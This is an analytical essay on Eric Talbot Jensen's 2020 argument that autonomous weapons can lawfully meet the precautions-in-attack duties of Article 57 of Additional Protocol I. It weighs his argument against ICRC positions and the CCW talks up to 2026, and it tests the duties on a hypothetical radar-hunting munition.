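# Eric Talbot Jensen on autonomous weapons and the duty to take precautions in attack

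## What must an attacker do to spare civilians, and what does Jensen ask about it?

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues that the law on sparing civilians in attacks does not require a human to make each targeting decision. In his view, an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, may lawfully make these decisions if it can comply with the same rules. He adds that one of those rules counts in favour of such weapons.

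The rules for sparing civilians belong to the law of armed conflict, which governs how belligerents may fight, whatever their reasons for going to war. Lawyers also call it international humanitarian law, and Jensen uses the two names interchangeably. Its starting point is the principle of distinction, under which attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, while an apartment can become one if the enemy commands its forces from it.

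An attack on a lawful target can kill civilians nearby without violating the rule of distinction. Lawyers call this incidental civilian harm, and the rule of proportionality limits it. An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive, the attacker has a further duty to take precautions, which are steps to reduce that harm.

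The duty to take precautions in attack entered treaty law late, as Jean-François Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006). Early treaties required attackers to warn civilians of a coming attack, but lawyers had to derive any wider duty from custom and a broad reading of the Hague and Geneva Conventions. A diplomatic conference held from 1974 to 1977 then wrote the duties into Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and codifies the rules on attacks in wars between states.

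### What Article 57 requires

In plain words, the article sets these duties:

- Constant care, Article 57(1): in all military operations, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Verification, Article 57(2)(a)(i): those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it.
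- Means and methods, Article 57(2)(a)(ii): the same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid incidental civilian harm or at least keep it to a minimum.
- Proportionality, Article 57(2)(a)(iii): they must not launch an attack that they can expect to cause excessive civilian harm.
- Cancellation, Article 57(2)(b): the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it enjoys special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
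- Warning, Article 57(2)(c): the attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- Choice of target, Article 57(3): where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

Jensen works through all of these except the duty to warn, which the article leaves out without explanation.

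The duty of constant care is broader than the others because it applies to "military operations", which include troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats as well as "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the enemy. Quéguiner concludes from this wording that Article 57(1) creates obligations of its own and is more than a preamble. *Principle of precautions*, in the cyber law toolkit of NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes constant care as a duty of conduct that requires more as the risk to civilians rises. An army can therefore breach the duty with a machine that never fires, such as an autonomous supply truck that runs people over.

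Quéguiner explains the duty to verify targets in the most detail. A commander who checked the target properly and was still mistaken has not necessarily broken the rule. But a commander in doubt must obtain more information before attacking, and suspicion alone is not enough. Quéguiner gives the example of the American campaign against senior Iraqi figures in 2003. According to the reports Quéguiner relies on, US forces struck buildings on evidence that some high-ranking person was inside, without firm knowledge of who it was. Quéguiner finds this hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, because an attacker targeting a particular individual must know that individual's name and function.

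The same war showed how much verification depends on time. Quéguiner draws on an account by Human Rights Watch, which reported that American assessments of likely civilian harm usually worked well for targets planned in advance but worked much worse for "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and leave only minutes to decide.

American military lawyers use an example in training that illustrates the rule on choosing between targets. A commander wants to stop the enemy from using a railway. Bombing the central station would do this, but civilians live around it. Cutting the lines in open country might work equally well. If the two attacks offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the commander to cut the lines, even if the civilian harm from bombing the station would not have been excessive.

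The duties to verify targets and to choose means that spare civilians extend only to what is "feasible", a word Additional Protocol I does not define. The usual definition comes from a 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose member states now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may therefore decline a precaution that is physically possible if it would cause too great a military disadvantage, but the definition does not say how great that disadvantage must be.

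Feasibility also depends on the attacker's resources. Quéguiner reads the verification rule as requiring belligerents to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them, but not to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. A well-equipped air force must therefore do more than a poorly equipped one to comply with the same rule. The proportionality rule is not limited to what is feasible, so an attacker who has done everything feasible must still hold back if the expected harm is excessive.

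Jensen never defines "feasible", although the word appears in two of the provisions the article analyses. This gap matters because the word's meaning largely determines whether an attacker must use a more discriminating machine or may do without a human check.

### Whom the rules bind

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. The great majority of states have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Turkey, alone among NATO members, have not, according to *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024), a primer on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute. States outside the Protocol are still subject to customary law, which consists of rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

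Jensen treats Article 57(2) as customary law. The ICRC takes a similar view in its study of customary law, first published in 2005. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), which is part of that study, states the duty of constant care and the duty to take all feasible precautions as a customary rule.

The United States accepts many of the Protocol's provisions on the same basis, though sometimes with its own interpretation. The Pentagon sets out its position in a Law of War Manual, first issued in June 2015 and updated for the third time in July 2023. When it announced that update, it described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also described a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets. James A. Schoettler, a lawyer who has written a textbook with Jensen,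 calls it remarkable that the Pentagon treats this presumption as customary law, because the United States had long denied that it was.

The American position on Article 57(3) is narrower. For decades the United States has denied that this provision reflects customary international law. In December 2016 the Pentagon added a similar rule to its law of war manual, but it applies only "provided that all other factors are equal". According to Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual*, those factors include the risk to the attacker's own forces and the combat power the attack would use. If cutting the railway lines takes more sorties than bombing the station, the options are not equal and the rule does not apply. A Defense Department official confirmed at the time that the new text clarified the American view without changing it.

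This disagreement matters to Jensen's argument because Article 57(3) is the rule he thinks counts in favour of autonomous weapons, yet his paper's claim about customary law covers only Article 57(2). The United States is the obvious candidate to field such weapons at scale, and it says it is bound only by the weaker version.

### The author and the origin of the article

Jensen spent twenty years in the US Army, first as a cavalry officer and then as a military lawyer. He served as a legal adviser in Baghdad and as chief of the Army's International Law Branch, according to BYU Law's profile *Eric T. Jensen*. He has taught at Brigham Young University since 2011, apart from a year as special counsel to the Pentagon's General Counsel (2016–2017, according to BYU Law's curriculum vitae *Eric Talbot Jensen*). He also belonged to both groups of experts that wrote the Tallinn Manuals (2013 and 2017)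 on how existing international law applies to cyber operations.

The 2020 article came out of a project on autonomous cyber capabilities at NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, and the centre republished it in 2021 as a book chapter. That origin explains why Jensen turns to cyber weapons after nearly every rule, usually with support from the second Tallinn Manual. On constant care, for example, Jensen quotes the manual's experts as requiring awareness of the situation throughout a cyber operation, not only during its preparation. The cyber discussion is largely hypothetical, though, since Jensen acknowledges that no public record exists of anyone using a fully autonomous cyber tool.

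Jensen and Makayla Beitler published an article on battlefield AI and war crimes prosecutions in 2024, and Jensen gave a talk on AI and the recognition of surrender in September 2025. The closest successor to the 2020 article is Hofstetter and Jensen (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*. They hold that the core principles of the law remain robust and need no wholesale reform, but they expect new technology to put growing pressure on the application of those principles. They call for "nuanced adaptation" of several concepts, including precautions. This position is more cautious than Jensen's in 2020, when he described the rule on means and methods as technology-neutral and found that it placed no additional limitation on autonomous weapons. Most recently, Schmitt and Jensen (2026), in *Law as “Friction”*, criticised assessments of war that treat compliance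 with the law merely as a constraint.

### What Jensen means by autonomy

States and scholars have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Jensen quotes the law professor Chris Jenks, who wrote in 2016 that the international community "cannot even agree about what they disagree about". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on the term.

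The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that performs the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets on its own. The rest of the weapon can be simple. The United Kingdom objects that focusing on particular functions is unlikely to secure human control, which it says comes from many safeguards throughout a weapon's life, from development to use.

Jensen borrows a different definition from Tim McFarland, who wrote for the same NATO project. Under this definition, a weapon system is autonomous when it has an "intent", meaning an encoded goal, purpose or task, and can act within its environment to further that goal. The definition doesn't mention targets, so taken literally it would cover an ordinary guided missile, which has an encoded task and steers itself towards completing it. In practice Jensen uses a narrower definition, because he says in the article's introduction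 that the key aspect of autonomy is selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. The two definitions therefore cover much the same weapons for the purposes of his argument.

The ICRC's and McFarland's definitions differ in what they suggest about control. The ICRC ties its definition to the danger that humans will lose control over the use of force. As Jensen applies McFarland's definition, an autonomous weapon can still be under human control, or it can operate without constant or even decisive control.

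Some weapons of this kind have been in service for years. Jensen's examples include the Phalanx, a gun system that defends against incoming fire, and the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area a human has designated and strikes enemy radars that match set parameters. These are fairly easy cases, since a radar emits a recognisable signal and few civilians own one. More recent uses are harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, and that AI identified the targets, according to the drones' maker.

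A broad definition of autonomous weapons covers both the Harpy and the Bakhmut drones, and the choice of definition can favour either side of the debate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians rely on too broad a definition. The same caution applies when Jensen cites the success of autonomous weapons already in use as a reason to doubt that a ban will come about. A radar-hunting weapon's good record is weak evidence about how well a weapon that must recognise people would perform.

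Jensen's article also excludes "cognitive" systems, though it covers systems that use artificial intelligence or machine learning to adjust how they make decisions. Jensen offers no test for telling the two apart, and the surrounding text makes the distinction less clear. Jensen first separates autonomous weapons from future weapons that may use artificial intelligence, on the ground that artificial intelligence "includes cognition", but then includes weapons that use it as long as they are not cognitive. Near the end of the article, Jensen describes autonomous systems in general as using ongoing machine learning and artificial intelligence.

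A later passage may show what Jensen means by "cognitive". In it, he mentions research on joining biologically realistic neural networks to computer hardware, which might one day produce a weapon with "thinking and processing elements". If he is excluding only machines of that sort, the article covers nearly every weapon that anyone is building now. But if "cognitive" refers to any system that learns, draws inferences and reasons about what it observes, he is excluding many of the weapons that he elsewhere expects to outperform human soldiers.

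## Does the law require a human to make the targeting judgment?

Jensen answers no, mainly because states have never agreed on such a requirement. States and campaigners accept that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it requires a human to select and attack the targets. Jensen therefore treats compliance with the existing rules as the only test.

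### The argument from disagreement

Most of the statements Jensen relies on come from the CCW talks in Geneva in March 2019. Greece and Germany held that the law requires some degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets. The United Kingdom argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action of a weapon may be neither practical nor desirable, and that the right approach depends on the operational context. It also saw no clear evidence that existing law was inadequate. The law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that even the level at which humans must exercise control was unsettled. The commander who sets the rules of engagement has a different kind of control from the commander who orders an attack, and the soldier who carries out the order may have a third kind.

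Jensen finds his clearest support in a speech that Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Department of Defense, gave to an Israeli military conference in May 2019. Ney saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He argued that the existing treaties are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and that human control can help achieve these but is not an end in itself. He also warned against new principles that would stigmatise technology capable of improving compliance. The speech is good evidence of the American position, but Ney spoke for only one government, and the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

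Jensen's most explicit argument that no rule exists because states disagree appears in a companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). After surveying states' views, he finds no consensus and infers that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage targets. He accepts that states may agree on such a requirement later.

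This inference works for a new customary rule on human control, because open disagreement among states is strong evidence that they have not accepted one. It works less well for Article 57, which already binds the states that ratified it. A treaty's meaning depends first on its words, read in context and in light of its purpose. Later agreement among the parties can help settle that meaning, but if they disagree, someone still has to interpret the words. So the lack of agreement that Article 57 requires human judgment does not show that it requires none, and states have not agreed that a machine may make the judgment either.

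States had also agreed on more than Jensen's article suggests. In 2019 the CCW's group of governmental experts, where member states discuss autonomous weapons, affirmed that human judgment is "essential" to ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) quotes this finding and cites a 2022 joint statement in which 70 states emphasised that humans must exert appropriate control, judgment and involvement. Jensen cites several national statements from the group's 2019 meetings but does not discuss the group's finding.

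Jensen could reply, however, that the experts did not specify when a human must exercise this judgement. An official might do so when reviewing the weapon, an engineer when programming the types of target it may attack, or a commander when deciding to launch it. None of them would judge each target individually.

### "Best possible" or "best humanly possible"

Jensen also set out a view of the law's purpose in *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog that does not speak for the organisation. He asked whether the law aims to give the victims of war the "best protections possible" or the "best protections humanly possible". The second aim would require humans to keep making the decisions, despite their errors, while the first would allow a machine to make them if it protected people better. In his 2020 article on precautions, he rewords the choice as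 "best application possible" or "best application humanly possible", and favours the first.

The 2018 post illustrates the difference with a crowd that contains both civilians and a hostile fighter. An autonomous weapon connected to sensors across the area might pick out the fighter from data that no human could observe or process in time. Jensen argues that if the weapon reached the correct conclusion more often than people do, it would not matter that no human had applied the principle of distinction. He reasons similarly about proportionality, where the better application might be the one that accomplishes the mission with the least civilian harm.

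Jensen adds that doubting machines will ever perform so well does not answer the legal question. He is right, because a forecast about technology cannot settle whether the law excludes decisions by machines. Each weapon would also have to pass a weapons review, the legal examination that states must carry out before using a new weapon, so he is not proposing to deploy weapons merely in the hope that they will perform well.

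But in choosing between two standards, Jensen merges the question of how good a targeting decision must be with that of who must make it. The law could require the best possible decision and still assign it to a person, who would then have to use the sensor network and take its output seriously. Similarly, a program that made fewer mistakes than criminal juries could not lawfully replace them for that reason alone. Jensen considers machines that support human decision-makers, but he treats them as the fallback if the law requires only what is "humanly possible".

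Article 57 also adopts neither standard. It requires feasible precautions, and its proportionality rule prohibits excessive harm, which is a different test from causing the least harm. Jensen's standard is therefore better understood as an argument about the purpose of the law. That argument has force because, if the rules exist to spare civilians, an interpretation that results in more civilian deaths needs a good justification.

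To support his view, Jensen quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the "human-centered paradigm" of the law merely a product of its history. But this point partly supports the opposing view, because if the law developed around human decisions, that history is a reason to read the existing text as addressed to humans, whatever states might write in future.

### Who plans or decides upon an attack

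The duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen uses these words to answer critics who say that autonomous weapons leave nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful attack. He reads the phrase as covering people at every level of command, not only whoever fires the weapon.

The phrase was already controversial at the diplomatic conference of the 1970s. Switzerland objected that it might burden junior personnel with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, and said it would interpret the obligations as applying only to the high command. Jensen lists similar statements from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a very large majority of delegations nevertheless wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make grave decisions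 about civilians. The commentary concludes that the high command has a duty to instruct its personnel well enough to act correctly.

This history supports Jensen on the point he most needs, that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into battle remains responsible for the result, but it does not support replacing human judgment. The delegates disagreed about which ranks should bear the duties, and every position assumed that people would bear them.

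Jensen then cites an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot is ordered to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, the pilot has been briefed, and the target's details are loaded into the aircraft's systems. Bad weather then prevents the pilot from seeing the target properly, so the pilot has to trust the superiors who validated the target, the onboard computer that suggests when to release the weapon, and the guidance system that steers it. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

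The example is a response to Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who wrote in a 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, without cognitive clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof argues that military control is distributed among many people, and that focusing on the last person in the chain misses how armed forces work. Jensen adds that attacks like the one in the example happen all the time, and that artillery and most other weapons fired beyond the line of sight raise the same issue.

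Ekelhof's example of the pilot shows that people can make the judgment well before an attack and from far away. But in that example people chose a particular position as the target, and a lawyer examined it. The ICRC points out that the users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific person or object that will trigger a strike, and will probably not know in advance when or where it will happen. The comparison with the pilot is closest for a weapon such as the Harpy, whose operators at least choose the area and the kind of radar, and it becomes weaker as the range of possible targets widens.

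Jensen concludes that there is "no accountability gap" because control over autonomous weapons is distributed. Responsibility extends to local, operational and strategic commanders, and also to those who research, produce, review and approve the weapon. He also cites law professor Laura Dickinson's proposal for administrative accountability, meaning inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces or the wider government. Dickinson considers it especially useful for autonomous weapons because most crimes require intent, which prosecutors may often be unable to prove when a machine selected the target.

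If criminal law often cannot hold anyone liable, that reasoning still leaves a gap in criminal accountability, even if inquiries and reforms can partly fill it. The wording of Article 57 also fits some people on Jensen's list poorly. An engineer who trained a target-recognition model years before a war has not, in any ordinary sense, planned or decided upon an attack. Jensen appears to recognise this limit when he says that those involved in cyber operations bear the duty "to the extent that" they plan or decide upon the attack. Many people may also contribute to an attack without any one of them doing enough wrong to be answerable.

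### The ICRC's reply, and what the machine has to do

The ICRC reads the same phrase, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", as evidence against Jensen. It argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can operate only through the decisions and actions of human beings, and that some rules, such as the one containing this phrase, address those human beings expressly. In its view, the people who plan, decide upon or carry out attacks must themselves determine whether those attacks are lawful, and they remain accountable for those judgments.

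The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but says a human must judge whether their output is sufficient for the attack to comply with the law. A human must also make the legal assessment, including whether an object is a military objective. The ICRC rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon decides anything, since a human always decides to launch it. In its view, the attack begins when the weapon is activated, so it expects the user to assess every strike that might follow. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the targets and the surroundings.

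This interpretation comes from an influential organisation but does not bind states. Jensen replied to an earlier version of it that the text of the provision does not clearly require human judgment. The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which might suggest that existing law does not contain everything it asks for. It says new rules would uphold and strengthen the existing framework and give developers and users the clarity they need to comply.

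The wording of Article 57 supports the ICRC's view of who bears the duties, since "those who plan or decide" most naturally means people. It is less clear about how those people must carry them out. Commanders already verify targets through scouts, radar operators and satellite images, and nobody thinks the law requires them to inspect each target in person. The difficult case is a commander who has good evidence that a weapon will strike only enemy radars within a given area. Jensen could say that this commander has verified the targets, while the ICRC would ask whether the commander could foresee every strike the weapon might make. Both positions involve a human judgment, but they differ over how much the commander must know before launch.

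Jensen's wording makes it harder to see how close the two positions are. He repeatedly writes that the weapon must be able to "apply" the law. For instance, the weapons review must ensure that it can apply the rule on means and methods, and a state may not field it unless it can apply the principle of distinction. He also includes the autonomous weapon among those who execute attacks and bear responsibility for precautions. But if the duties fall on the humans who launch the weapon, it is unclear why the machine must apply the law as well. Gunners and their commanders must have good reason to expect that firing an artillery shell will comply with the law, though the shell itself does not apply it.

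Jensen may use "apply" to mean "produce results that comply". In that case the machine is a tool, and he has shown only that no human needs to judge each target separately. Someone must still judge that using the weapon in a given place and for a given period will be lawful, which the ICRC also asks for, though with much stricter conditions. Jensen may instead mean that the machine makes the legal judgment in place of a human. He would then need to explain how a duty addressed to planners and decision-makers can pass to a machine, which nobody can hold to account. The first reading fits the rest of his argument better, because his answer on accountability relies on humans bearing the duties.

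### The Geneva talks since 2020

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus after three years of work under its latest mandate. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, according to a transcript in the United Nations record *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said it includes a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how humans exercise that control and judgement.

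Delegations had argued over this wording. A year earlier, they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records. The ICRC (2026), in a working paper on the August draft, singled out the requirement of "human judgement and control" and the practical measures attached to it. The final phrase is "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer directly modifies "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

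The report also contains a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which states lacked when Jensen wrote. It depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, the chair explained that it includes systems that pick their own objects to attack from a category of targets. He contrasted this with a specific group that the personnel have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. Ekelhof's pilot differs from an autonomous weapon searching for targets in the same way.

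This agreement weakens Jensen's premise that states share no position on human judgment, though by less than its wording suggests. A state could endorse the phrase "control and human judgement" and still hold, with Jensen, that one judgment before launch is enough. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also stressed that the elements create no new obligations and do not necessarily reflect customary law. At the preparatory meeting, Russia described human control as important for compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

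The review conference then considered the text, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. According to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian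 objections and notes that the instrument may carry no legal obligations. A Swissinfo summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate.

Three days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

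In 2020 Jensen predicted that proposed bans on autonomous weapons were "unlikely to be successful", and so far he has been right. His reasons were that there is no legal obstacle to weapons that comply with the law, that weapons reviews are rigorous, and that autonomous weapons already in use have been successful. But the reports from Geneva suggest that there is no ban because the CCW decides by consensus, which lets a few states that possess the technology stop a treaty that most of the others want. The lack of a ban is therefore weak evidence for Jensen's view of what existing law requires.

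The instrument that emerges may not contradict Jensen much. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may regulate instead. Jensen accepts that a weapon unable to comply with the law is unlawful, so an instrument that forbade only such weapons would be consistent with his main conclusion. If a binding instrument required a human to approve each target, that conclusion would no longer hold for the states that joined.

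## Can an autonomous weapon meet each of the precautions?

Jensen finds nothing in Articles 57(1) and 57(2) that rules out autonomous weapons. He concludes, with little variation, that each duty he examines applies to these weapons as to any others, and that a state may not field one that cannot comply. He leaves open whether any autonomous weapon can comply.

The duties are easier to test on a single case. Suppose an air force launches a loitering munition, similar to the Israeli Harpy that Jensen mentions, to hunt enemy radars over a set area for six hours. This imagined munition detects only radar emissions, and nobody can recall it. In the fourth hour it finds a radar, and a civilian bus has just stopped beside it.

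### Constant care

Jensen relies on Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja for the duty of constant care, which covers unarmed machines as well as weapons. In a post published by the ICRC (2018), they argued that an army must design its driverless ground vehicles to avoid injuring civilians. They also argued that its pilotless aircraft must keep clear of civilian air traffic and must not crash into civilian property when they lose contact with the operator. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* draws on Jensen for a similarly broad reading of the duty. It notes that the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found no state contesting the duty, even among those not party to the Protocol.

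The duty of constant care probably suits machines best of all the duties, because engineers can measure how often a vehicle hits things. The requirement that care be "constant" is harder to meet. Jensen quotes the experts behind the second Tallinn Manual, who held that everyone involved in a cyber operation must fulfil the duty and may not ignore the operation's effects on civilians at any time. Malware that spreads by itself after its operators have stopped watching meets that standard only if careful design beforehand counts as constant care. Jensen says that operators must ensure the system "can exercise constant care", which suggests that he thinks careful design does count, but he gives no argument for this.

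For the radar hunter, constant care means planning a route away from airliners and knowing where the munition will come down if it runs out of fuel. The air force can do both before launch.

### Verifying the target

Jensen says that the duty to verify targets "effectively restates" the principle of distinction, and he then asks only whether a machine can distinguish. But the duty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so a commander who bombs the right building by luck, without checking, has breached it. An accurate weapon is therefore not enough to satisfy the duty, and someone must also have used the available information.

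In the example, that means looking for civilian radars in the area before launch. Nathan G. Wood, who defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that missiles homing on radar emissions may strike civilian radar stations, and concludes that operators must know what else in the area could attract the weapon. If the air force has checked and found only military radars, it has a good case that it verified its targets. The bus does not change this, because the munition is not aiming at it.

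Other targets are harder. The ICRC says that an autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a general profile of a target, such as a shape or a heat signature. This works tolerably for radars, tanks and warships, which are military by nature. But a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it serves a military use, and a truck of the same shape may be carrying people fleeing. A person's status can change within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce similar sensor readings to one about to raise it to fire.

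Wood replies that the law protects soldiers who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise gestures such as raised hands. Wood supports the second claim with reports about South Korean defensive systems, but these are weak evidence that a weapon moving through a city could do the same. Wood's better reply is that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it does not require a pilot to notice a wounded soldier whom an infantryman would see. This argument works much better for an autonomous weapon that does a pilot's job than for one that replaces an infantryman.

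### Choosing means and methods

Jensen argues that the rule on means and methods is technology-neutral and places no additional limit on autonomous weapons. He draws on Marco Longobardo, who writes that the rules protecting civilians are the same whether armies fight with swords, muskets or robots.

The ICRC also calls the law technology-neutral, yet it concludes that the law strictly constrains these weapons. Both can be true because a rule that applies equally to every weapon can be much harder to satisfy with some of them. This rule in particular depends on a weapon's features, because the attacker must consider how much civilian harm each available option would cause.

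People apply this rule before the weapon does anything. In the example, planners could cut the flight from six hours to one, leave main roads out of the search area, or launch at night when no buses run. If such a step is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians, the rule requires it. The ICRC adds that a technical safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not by itself fulfill the duty.

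### Proportionality and the labelling problem

Lawyers usually test proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen follows on this point, argues that the principle developed through that standard but does not inherently depend on a commander's judgment, so legal standards suited to autonomous weapons could replace the commander standard. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the Martens Clause, which preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. Kurosaki replies that the clause is meant to protect people, so it supports using a machine that protects them better.

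Kurosaki may be right that the idea of proportionality does not require a human. But this is an argument about how the law could adapt, and nobody has yet written the new standards. Until someone does, a court would have little to judge a machine's conclusion by except what a reasonable commander would have thought.

An autonomous weapon would also lack much of the information it needs. According to the ICRC, an attacker that sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system may judge the value of each strike in light of that assault. But the munition cannot detect when that value changes. Destroying the radar beside the bus might matter a great deal in the first hour, when bombers are about to pass, and hardly at all in the fourth, when they are home.

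The computer scientist Venkatasubramanian (2019) describes a more basic obstacle, in a passage that Jensen quotes at length. A system that learns from data usually needs examples labeled with the correct answer. Engineers can label thousands of pictures "tank" or "not a tank", and people will mostly agree on the labels. To teach a system proportionality in the same way, engineers would have to label past or imagined attacks "excessive" or "not excessive". Experienced commanders would disagree about many of these labels, and the law gives no formula for deciding which are correct.

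Venkatasubramanian suggests that this vagueness is deliberate. It leaves room for context and expert judgment, and it lets others contest a decision later, when the commander must defend it by explaining how the situation looked at the time. The precise label that the machine needs "almost cannot exist by design". Engineers could train the system on the majority view of a panel of officers, but it would learn to predict the panel's votes and could not give the officers' reasons when someone challenged a strike.

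Jensen says that this passage perhaps best describes the question autonomous weapons raise. He argues that, despite "potential technological and conceptual limitations", none of the provisions is an insurmountable *legal* obstacle. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines cannot currently exercise human-like judgment, and says it is unclear what future technology might allow. On his account, any state that fields an autonomous weapon must still ensure that the proportionality rule is applied. This condition is sound, but it does not address Venkatasubramanian's doubt that engineers could train a system to satisfy it.

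Jensen could give a better answer, which is that planners could replace the vague standard with a stricter one that a machine can measure, such as an instruction to break off if any vehicle is within 200 metres of the radar. Engineers can label vehicles in training data. The munition would need a camera, and it would leave some radars intact that it could lawfully have destroyed, but it would not have to weigh lives against military advantage. However, an enemy who learned of the instruction could protect every radar by parking a vehicle beside it. People would also have to make the legal judgment when they chose the distance, so this answer supports the use of autonomous weapons but not the idea that the machine itself applies the law.

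### When the attack begins, and who can stop it

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack raises the question of when the attack starts. Jensen notes that some attacks, such as launching a missile or firing a field gun, cannot be stopped once they are under way. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that this has been true of projectiles since a human first threw a rock in anger. Until the launch, the attacker must keep checking that the attack is still lawful and call it off if it is not.

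Jensen then demands more of autonomous weapons, all of which "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack", whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors. He considers this partly a matter of design and sees nothing in the construction of such weapons that would prevent it. His example, from the Tallinn Manual, is a human operator who monitors a network while waiting for permission to launch a cyber attack. It does not address the more difficult case of a machine that has to check after launch.

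This demand is hard to reconcile with the comparison to missiles. If the attack begins when the munition leaves its launcher, the munition is like a missile, and the law does not require anyone to be able to stop it. If the attack begins only when the munition dives at a radar, the attacker must still be able to call it off during the hours before. Jensen never says which view he takes, but his demand fits the second, and the blind munition in the example would not meet that demand. He cites the success of autonomous weapons already in use without asking whether they would meet it.

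The missile comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a missile usually reaches its target within minutes of someone choosing it. Over six hours, buses and people move, and nobody has chosen which radar the munition will strike.

The ICRC counts each strike as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that views differ. The user must therefore assess in advance the whole area and period in which the weapon will be active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would limit that area and period and keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians or civilian objects are present.

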